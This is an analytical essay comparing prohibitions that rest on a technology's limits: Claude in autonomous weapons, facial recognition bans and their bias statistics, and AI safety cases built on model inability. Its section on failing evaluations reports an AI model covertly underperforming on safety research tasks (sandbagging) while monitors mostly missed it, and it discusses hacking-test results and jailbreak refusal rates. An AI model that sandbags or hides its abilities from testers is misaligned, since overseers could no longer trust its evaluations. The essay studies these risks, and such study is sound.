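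A rule requiring a human to decide could still hold however much the model improved. But Amodei was explaining why a past use was allowed, which does not show that he had stopped believing the argument about reliability. Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn that argument, or to have said whether it applies equally to newer models such as Mythos, which it announced in April. Mythos's skill in cybersecurity is weak evidence of whether it could tell a fighter from a civilian.

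The strike also shows that the exclusion covered little. The American military uses Claude in Palantir's Maven system, which generates targets, ranks them and helps choose weapons. If a model is too unreliable to attack on its own, its suggestions may also be wrong. The exclusion then protects civilians only if officers catch the mistakes.

### Why a supplier might still argue this way

A company claims less power when it refuses a use of its product on technical grounds than when it refuses on moral grounds. A manufacturer has good standing to say that its product is unfit for a purpose, and Anthropic, which trains and tests Claude, knows things about the model's failures that a customer may not. But Anthropic has no special authority on whether machines should ever decide to kill, and a government can reasonably say that voters and their representatives should settle that.

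Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic wanted to sell Claude for most purposes and withhold it for two, which could be described as either declining some business or keeping control. Amodei did offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

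Amodei may also have chosen the technical argument because he believed it. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons could become vital to national defence cannot honestly claim that they would always be morally wrong.

Anthropic's claim about reliability can be tested, unlike a claim about human dignity. The two sides could have agreed on a task, a maximum error rate and a set of realistic trials. If they had allowed one wrongful attack per 1,000 decisions, about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake would have given 95% confidence that the system met the limit. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy would try to create different ones. Each new model would also need its own test. If the system had passed, Anthropic would have had only its argument about oversight left. If it had failed, the Pentagon would have had its own reason to wait. Neither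 side appears to have published such a test.

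## Facial recognition and the argument from biased errors

Critics of facial recognition, unlike Anthropic, could cite published measurements from the start. Researchers found that the software made far more mistakes with some groups than with others, and between 2019 and 2021 about two dozen American cities and states restricted its use. The software was already improving when the first bans passed and kept improving afterward.

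### A test of guessing sex from a face

The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Existing collections of test photos showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

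| Company | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men | Error rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Some of the African portraits were of poorer quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistent. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there with men or with lighter-skinned women, but it got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong, compared with the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

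The companies quickly fixed much of this. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for the paper *Actionable Auditing*, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon's software, which the original study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

These figures measure how well software guesses a person's sex, not how well it identifies people. Guessing sex means putting one photo into one of two categories, while identification uses different software to compare two photos and score how similar they are. Buolamwini and Gebru were clear about which task they had tested and called for similar tests of identification, but many people who cited them were less careful about the distinction.

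### The same pattern in identification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18 million photos of 8.5 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people had widely used the studies of software that guesses a person's sex to condemn face recognition, which those studies had not covered. But they also found large gaps between demographic groups in face recognition error rates.

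An algorithm can match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a miss). False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. When the algorithms compared good-quality portraits, false matches were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whose photos the developers train on. In a police search, a false match is the error that can get an innocent person arrested.

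Some of the most accurate search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable gap in false matches, so both sides cited the study as support. Buolamwini called it "a comprehensive rebuttal" of people who said the industry had overcome bias, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed bans, responded with *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). Buolamwini was right about most of the software, although the think tank was right about some of the best, and neither claim is enough to determine which kind a particular police force has bought.

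### What the bans rested on

San Francisco passed the first city ban on facial recognition in May 2019. The city warned in its ordinance that the technology would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". Only the warning about racial injustice could depend on the software making errors, and it doesn't have to, because police can also use accurate software unfairly.

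Other lawmakers combined the arguments similarly. Oakland's ban followed in July, and its sponsor, Rebecca Kaplan, cited both biased results and the chilling effect on speech and religion. California then banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. The legislature found that the technology misidentified women, young people and people of colour, but it also made an argument from competence, finding that the technology amounted to making everyone show identification at all times.

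Boston came closest to relying on errors alone. Before the city council banned the technology in June 2020, the police commissioner, William Gross, said, "Until this technology is 100%, I'm not interested in it." His objection was capability-contingent, with an unusually strict standard, but the council's reasons for the ban included privacy and basic rights.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on their facial recognition software in the same month, soon after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and its chief executive condemned mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. None of the three named an error rate at which it would lift its limits.

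Much of the publicity for these restrictions was therefore about errors, but most of the written reasons included objections that would still apply to more accurate software. Accuracy also does little to explain when the restrictions were passed. Before any city acted, NIST had reported "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018. With good portraits, the best algorithms of 2018 could find a person among 12 million others with an error rate below 0.2%.

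### Choosing a threshold

The owner of a recognition system chooses the threshold for reporting a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. The same threshold normally applies to everyone, because the system cannot adjust itself to the person in the photo.

In a made-up example, a police force runs 1,000 searches for people who are in its database and 20,000 for people who are not. Half of those 20,000 searches are for people in group A and half are for people in group B, and the software is ten times as likely to produce a false match for group B as for group A.

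| Threshold | Misses (1,000 searches) | False matches, group A (10,000 searches) | False matches, group B (10,000 searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| High | 150 | 0 | 1 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one prevents 109 false matches and causes 130 more misses. The software is as biased as before, but the one remaining false match is not enough to show it. The force could truthfully report that a test had found no significant bias, then lower the threshold and bring back the biased false matches.

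In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when police should use 99%. But police did not have to follow that advice, and a sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software told Gizmodo that it set no threshold.

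In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured how the match threshold affected false matches in the live facial recognition system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. With a watchlist of 178,000 faces, it found no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 and above, and eight between 0.60 and 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches were significantly more common for Black people. Computer Weekly reports that at 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000, the system would falsely match about one passer-by in 6,000.

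The laboratory found no significant bias between 0.60 and 0.62, but eight mistakes are too few to rule it out. If a system made three times as many mistakes with one group as with another of equal size, eight mistakes would typically split six to two. An unbiased system would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

Results from the street give more reason for doubt. By the Metropolitan Police's count, eight of the ten people its cameras falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Even if half of the people walking past had been Black, a fair system would falsely flag eight or more Black people out of ten only about 5% of the time. Part of the imbalance may come from the watchlist, because a passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on a list that contains many people of the same ethnicity and sex.

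### The police database

British police also search stored photos for people seen on CCTV or phone footage. In December 2025 the Home Office admitted that the Police National Database's software for these searches was biased. At a low threshold, a search for someone who was not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. For Black women the rate was 9.9%.

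Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. They first ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Some of the lost leads were presumably correct, so the higher threshold did hinder investigations. By reversing the order, the chiefs accepted more false matches, mostly for Asian and Black people, in exchange for more leads.

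The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, could have objected but did not know about the problem. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces concluded that police had put the technology into use "without adequate safeguards", according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners.

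The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the laboratory had tested an Idemia algorithm for a new national matching service. Idemia was among the companies whose search software had shown no detectable gap in NIST's study six years earlier. The complaint about bias was therefore still true of the police database long after it had stopped being true of the best software on the market.

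The errors were apparently still biased in November 2026, when police inspectors reported that the algorithm for searching stored photos was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### What better software has not fixed

Algorithms still differ greatly in how evenly their errors fall across demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that one algorithm falsely matches East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. The gap is partly because the test database contains more than three times as many East Asian women, which creates more chances for a false match. Correcting for this reduces the factor to about 60. For another algorithm on the same test, no group's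 rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. According to NIST, leading algorithms are very accurate but still generally spread their errors unevenly.

In his June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) told engineers that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old and the new one is reasonably good. He listed exceptions, such as twins, children and injured faces. He also thinks software is far better at comparing strangers' faces than people are, especially people who are tired or untrained.

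Wrongful arrests have continued anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. Police in Detroit held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

Many police searches would be unsafe even with better software. Investigators often ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, without setting a minimum similarity score. If the offender is not in the database, all 50 are innocent, however good the algorithm is. A better algorithm may even make the investigator's job harder, because the innocent people at the top of its list will look more like the offender.

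Police are supposed to guard against false matches by investigating before they make an arrest. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes Florida officers who arrested people on the basis of candidate matches they should have treated as leads. The British inspectors likewise found investigators who did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Training and supervision could prevent many of these arrests, so this objection is also contingent, but on the competence of the police.

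### What became of the bans

Several governments soon relaxed their bans. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, but a year later it allowed them to use it for specified purposes. The new law requires software that scored at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Better accuracy clearly mattered here, because lawmakers made it the condition for lifting the ban. But a true positive rate measures how often software finds people who are in the database. The law set no numerical limit on false matches, a different error that leads to wrongful arrests.

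New Orleans loosened its ban mainly because of crime. The city banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022 at the request of the mayor and the police. Reuters reported in May 2022, in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, that homicides there had risen 67% over two years. In 2025 the Washington Post found that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the 2022 ordinance did not allow.

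California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras ended on 1 January 2023 because the legislature had given it a three-year term and did not renew it. Like the balloon ban of 1899, it expired on a set date, regardless of whether anyone had shown that the problem was solved. Vermont kept its statewide ban but in 2021 added an exception for investigating the sexual exploitation of children, based on the nature of the crime rather than any change in the software.

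San Francisco and Boston still had their bans in 2025. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had got around the ban by asking other police forces to run searches for them. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft still refused to sell to American police. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometric matching system for the British government, which critics thought was inconsistent with its promise. Police could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had never stopped selling to them.

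Rising crime explains the timing of the reversals better than improved accuracy does. Algorithms improved steadily throughout the decade, but the reversals clustered after murders in the United States rose by almost 30% in 2020. Opponents of the bans did cite better accuracy, which probably made the reversals easier to defend. The bans that survived were in places where many voters also objected to being watched, but these were also some of the most liberal cities in the country, so it is hard to tell whether that objection or the cities' general politics kept the bans in place.

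### The danger of software that works

Some critics had never wanted to rely on errors. In their August 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger pointed out that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, and that governments already hold millions of photos from driving licences and passports. Most people had stayed anonymous in public because identifying them took effort. Software that removes this effort would let officials follow anyone. Hartzog and Selinger wanted a complete ban before governments came to depend on the technology.

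This is an argument from competence, much like Amodei's about AI that combines purchased records, and it has become stronger since 2018. Grother searched for himself in a database that held photos of 12 million other people and only one of him, a portrait from 2004. In the 2023 version, algorithms could find him from a photo with his head turned 60 degrees from the camera, and by 2026 they could do it from a full profile.

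Fixing the bias would spare some Black people a wrongful arrest, but it would also make all of them easier to track. The writer Zoé Samudzi argued in 2019 that it was not progress to make Black people equally visible to software that the police would use against them.

The police reply that accuracy protects innocent people and that they do not follow everyone. Live systems look only for people on a watchlist, and the Metropolitan Police say they immediately delete the face data of anyone who does not match. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

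These limits answer much of the objection as long as the police keep to them. But they are policies, and the software would work just as well without them. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, Sampson (2026) argues that the more police can do with biometrics, the more they will have to assure the public about what they are not doing.

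Jones's comparison with DNA also helps her critics. Police normally need a physical sample to get someone's DNA, while a camera can record thousands of faces an hour without anyone's cooperation. Since 2012, British law has required police in England and Wales to destroy the DNA profiles of most people who are never convicted, but it has no equivalent rule for their photographs. The new statute the Home Office has announced could add one.

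## Releasing AI models because they cannot do serious harm

AI developers have argued that a model is safe to release because it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon or break into a power company, whereas critics of facial recognition cited its mistakes as a reason to restrict it. Both arguments fail as the technology improves, which leaves developers with one less reason to release a model and critics with one less reason to restrict a system. Anthropic has made both kinds of argument, since it also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons because the model was too unreliable.

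### From a harm to a test score

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, and compares them to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who cannot walk (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm might vouch that the diamond is safe, as trusted AI advisers might one day vouch for other systems (deference). Inability is the simplest argument because it does not depend on restraining the model or trusting it. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe even if anyone can download it and remove every restriction.

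The argument has six steps:

1. A team of testers lists the ways in which people could use the model, or the model could act by itself, to cause the harm.
2. The testers design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for those plans. A model that fails the proxy tasks should be unable to carry out the plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
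5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use.
6. The testers are about as good at finding harmful uses as the people who might try them.

Only step 3 is a test result. Step 5 is a forecast, and the other steps are judgements about whether the list of plans, the tasks and the training were good enough.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this structure to hacking. It first names an attacker, a method and a target, such as someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. To do this, the developer gives the model "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system and retrieving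 a hidden string of text, and compares its score with what people at each tier can do. The template starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. One is that a developer in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly.

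### How a dangerous model could fail the tests

A model can fail a proxy task for reasons that have little to do with the harm the task stands in for. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model did not complete the attack because it got stuck in the parts of the network that held ordinary computers, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The failure therefore showed little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

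Tests that are too easy cause a different problem. Once a model passes them, they cannot show how much more it can do. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledged in February that most of the tasks behind its main measure took people eight hours or less. It needed longer tasks to keep up with the models.

The testers may also fail to get the model's best work. Models often do much better with careful instructions, extra training, software that lets them use tools and work in stages, or more text to work with. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each simulated attack, and its results were still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might have got further.

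A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of it, but that view is out of date. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and its monitors mostly missed it. These tests did not measure dangerous abilities, but a model that quietly does worse at work it has doubts about might do the same when testers ask it to help with a weapon. Extra training on the task can expose some underperformance, though Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system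 might resist the training too.

Finally, people can make a model more capable after its release. Users write better software around it, and if they can download it, they can train it further. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for these improvements and withdraw the model, although it would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw it.

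### Biology: from "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's safety policy required stricter safeguards once a model passed a threshold for helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with them. The company had not established that Opus 4 passed the threshold, but it could no longer rely on the argument that the model fell below it, because it could not rule out that the model had passed, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

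Anthropic treated inconclusive tests as a sufficient reason for safeguards, so the evidence now had to rule out danger before a model could be released without them. A developer that instead waits for proof of danger can keep releasing models as long as its tests are inconclusive.

Better evidence about models from that period came nine months later, and it was mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The participants averaged less than 5 out of 30 on the researchers' scale of laboratory experience. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

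Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on computer tasks instead of laboratory work. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but AI made no clear difference on a set of long virology questions.

The two results are compatible, because knowing how to keep cells alive is different from doing it. But a developer that used written questions as its proxy task would have had to give up the inability argument, while one that used the laboratory trial could have kept it. Even the trial does not prove inability, since a study of 153 people can easily miss a modest effect.

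The trial's realism also made it slow. Its results came out seven or eight months after the models it tested, and by December 2026 those models were about a year and a half old. A developer deciding whether to release a new model cannot wait that long, so it has to rely on quicker tests that resemble the harm less closely.

By September 2026 Anthropic no longer claimed that its models were unable to help with known weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability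 before it happened. In biology, Anthropic can therefore still argue that its models lack the ability to do serious harm, but only for novel weapons.

### Hacking: eight months of test networks

AISI measures models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. Later models and versions soon did better.

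| Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Cooling Tower | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
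| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for the newer version of Mythos Preview. Anyone who had cited Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower as evidence of inability would have been wrong about its next version.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger security. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weakness planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

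Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution in reading the test result. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The first two made the test easier than a real attack. But switching off the safeguards was the right way to test an inability argument, because that argument is about what a model could do without safeguards.

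Another set of tests would have made this argument easier to defend. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model succeeded at 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category, "Elite". A developer could have cited the Elite result as evidence that the model could not break into the best-protected systems.

OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" threshold for models that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI had concluded by early August 2026 that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so.

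Developers cannot easily keep their models from getting better at hacking by not teaching them to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and working independently, which are what customers pay for.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous ability. If an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the best available model can do tasks that take such a person 10 hours, the margin is fourfold.

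Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models will manage 20-hour tasks after 3.6 months and 40-hour tasks after 7.2 months, so the fourfold margin lasts about seven months. In general, a margin lasts for the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings it contains (its base-2 logarithm).

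| Margin | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 16 times | 32 months | 18.8 months | 14.4 months |

Even a sixteenfold margin lasts only twice as long as a fourfold one. The two slower rates are AISI's estimates for hacking from November 2025 and February 2026, as given in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer with a fourfold margin in November 2025 could have expected it to last until March 2027, but under the February estimate that date would have moved up to about the end of August 2026.

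The trend describes each new generation of models, not a model already in use. The seven months are therefore roughly how long developers can rely on this margin to release new models. An older model may also become more dangerous as users improve the software around it, but the 3.6-month figure does not measure that.

Attackers also often don't need a model that succeeds half the time, because they can try again. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. An attack could therefore become practical well before the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) reaches 40 hours.

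The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the model in the example could really do 23-hour tasks, and the 40-hour estimate for the attack was right, the margin would last less than three months.

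Progress can also come in jumps. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research institute Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. One such release could use up a safety margin that its developer expected to last another seven months.

METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, and Epoch AI has cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correct answers are harder to check. Laboratory work may well be such a task, so the calculation is a poor guide to biological weapons. If AI's usefulness in the laboratory did double every 3.6 months, though, the delay between the models in the novice trial and the trial's publication would have been long enough to use up a fourfold margin.

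### Safeguards in place of inability

Researchers had expected inability arguments to stop working as AI improved. Clymer and colleagues rated them as strong evidence in general but weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and later have to argue that a capable model would not cause unacceptable harm.

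In hacking, developers made that change during 2026. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August and, days later, offered vetted security teams a less restricted version of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

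OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get through, OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely. Despite the large improvement, refusal supports a weaker safety claim than inability did, because a model that can hack but usually refuses is safe only if other measures stop the users who persist.

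A developer that relies on safeguards claims that neither users nor the model can get around them. This claim also weakens as either becomes more skilled. Clymer and colleagues still expect it to hold for more powerful systems than inability arguments do, partly because the developer knows its own defences and can keep testing and repairing them.

Safeguards on one company's model also don't prevent misuse of other models with the same abilities. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but it does not know whether open-weight developers will match the recent jumps in ability. If they do, attackers will be able to use a model that capable with its safeguards removed.

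### What happened to the thresholds

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a Critical rating. Its policy allows the release of a model at that level, but requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Anthropic's threshold worked the same way in May 2025. Once a model crossed the threshold, each company had to argue that its safeguards would prevent serious harm, rather than that the model was incapable of it.

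OpenAI appears to have kept the wording of its threshold when Astra reached it. Anthropic kept two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It first claimed that its models could not reach the lower one, and later claimed only that they could not reach the higher one.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A threshold based on forecasts allows for evidence arriving late, but outsiders have more trouble checking whether a company has applied it honestly.

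### Writing the argument down

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can rest on the model's inability to do serious harm, on safeguards, or on both. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers in such industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

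Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a fixed period of use, after which the developer must make the case again, and that auditors be able to revoke approval sooner if new evidence contradicts it. This would help with the step of an inability argument that stops being true over time. They also suggest setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe for that period, such as 0.1%. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, and prefer to describe the acceptable risk in words.

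Outsiders can judge a written argument only if they can see the evidence. Anthropic removed some passages from the published version of its report on its new safeguards, *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), including information that might help attackers. METR had more access than the public for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could speed up other AI developers.

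## Why some prohibitions lasted and others did not

Campaigners have a reason to prefer principled arguments, because engineers cannot answer them by building a better machine. This does not show that prohibitions won with principled arguments last longer, but the seven cases allow a rough test of whether they do.

| Case | Main argument | Form of the rule | Value to those who want it | Telling a breach from compliance | Did the incapacity end? | Outcome |
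|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons | Nobody could aim the bombs | Total ban for five years, then until a third conference | Low in 1899, high for air powers by 1907 | Easy | Steering improved by 1907, accuracy decades later | Air powers refused to renew it |
| Blinding lasers | The injury is excessive when the weapon works | Ban on use and transfer, no time limit | Low | Hard at the edges, because dazzlers are similar | Not relevant to the main argument | 111 parties, no confirmed breach |
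| Anti-personnel mines | They cannot recognise civilians and stay armed after wars | Total ban, no time limit | Moderate, but high for states that fear invasion | Fairly easy | Partly: timers work, but mines still cannot recognise civilians | 162 members, after five left and Lebanon joined; Ukraine declared a suspension |
| Autonomous weapons | They cannot recognise civilians; later, a human should decide | None yet | High | Hard | Not shown for the hardest tasks | No treaty |
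| Claude in autonomous weapons | The model is too unreliable | Contract term | High | Hard, since Anthropic could not see the military's use | Not shown | Pentagon rejected the term and moved to other suppliers |
| Police facial recognition | Biased errors, along with objections to being watched | City and state bans, some with expiry dates | High, especially when crime rises | Fairly hard | Largely, in the best software | Some bans kept, others relaxed or expired |
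| Release of AI models | The model cannot do serious harm, so release is safe | Company thresholds | High | Hard, because it depends on tests | Yes for hacking, partly for biology | Developers now rely on safeguards |

The laser ban has the cleanest record, and it is the only one that rested mainly on an objection that better technology would not answer. The balloon ban rested on the technology's limits, and it failed. These two cases fit the claim that principled prohibitions last longer, but the mine ban does not. Its supporters relied largely on what mines could not do, and arms makers had partly overcome those limits before anyone signed, yet nearly all its members have stayed. The release of AI models is weak evidence either way, because the models' limits were a reason to allow release, not to prohibit it.

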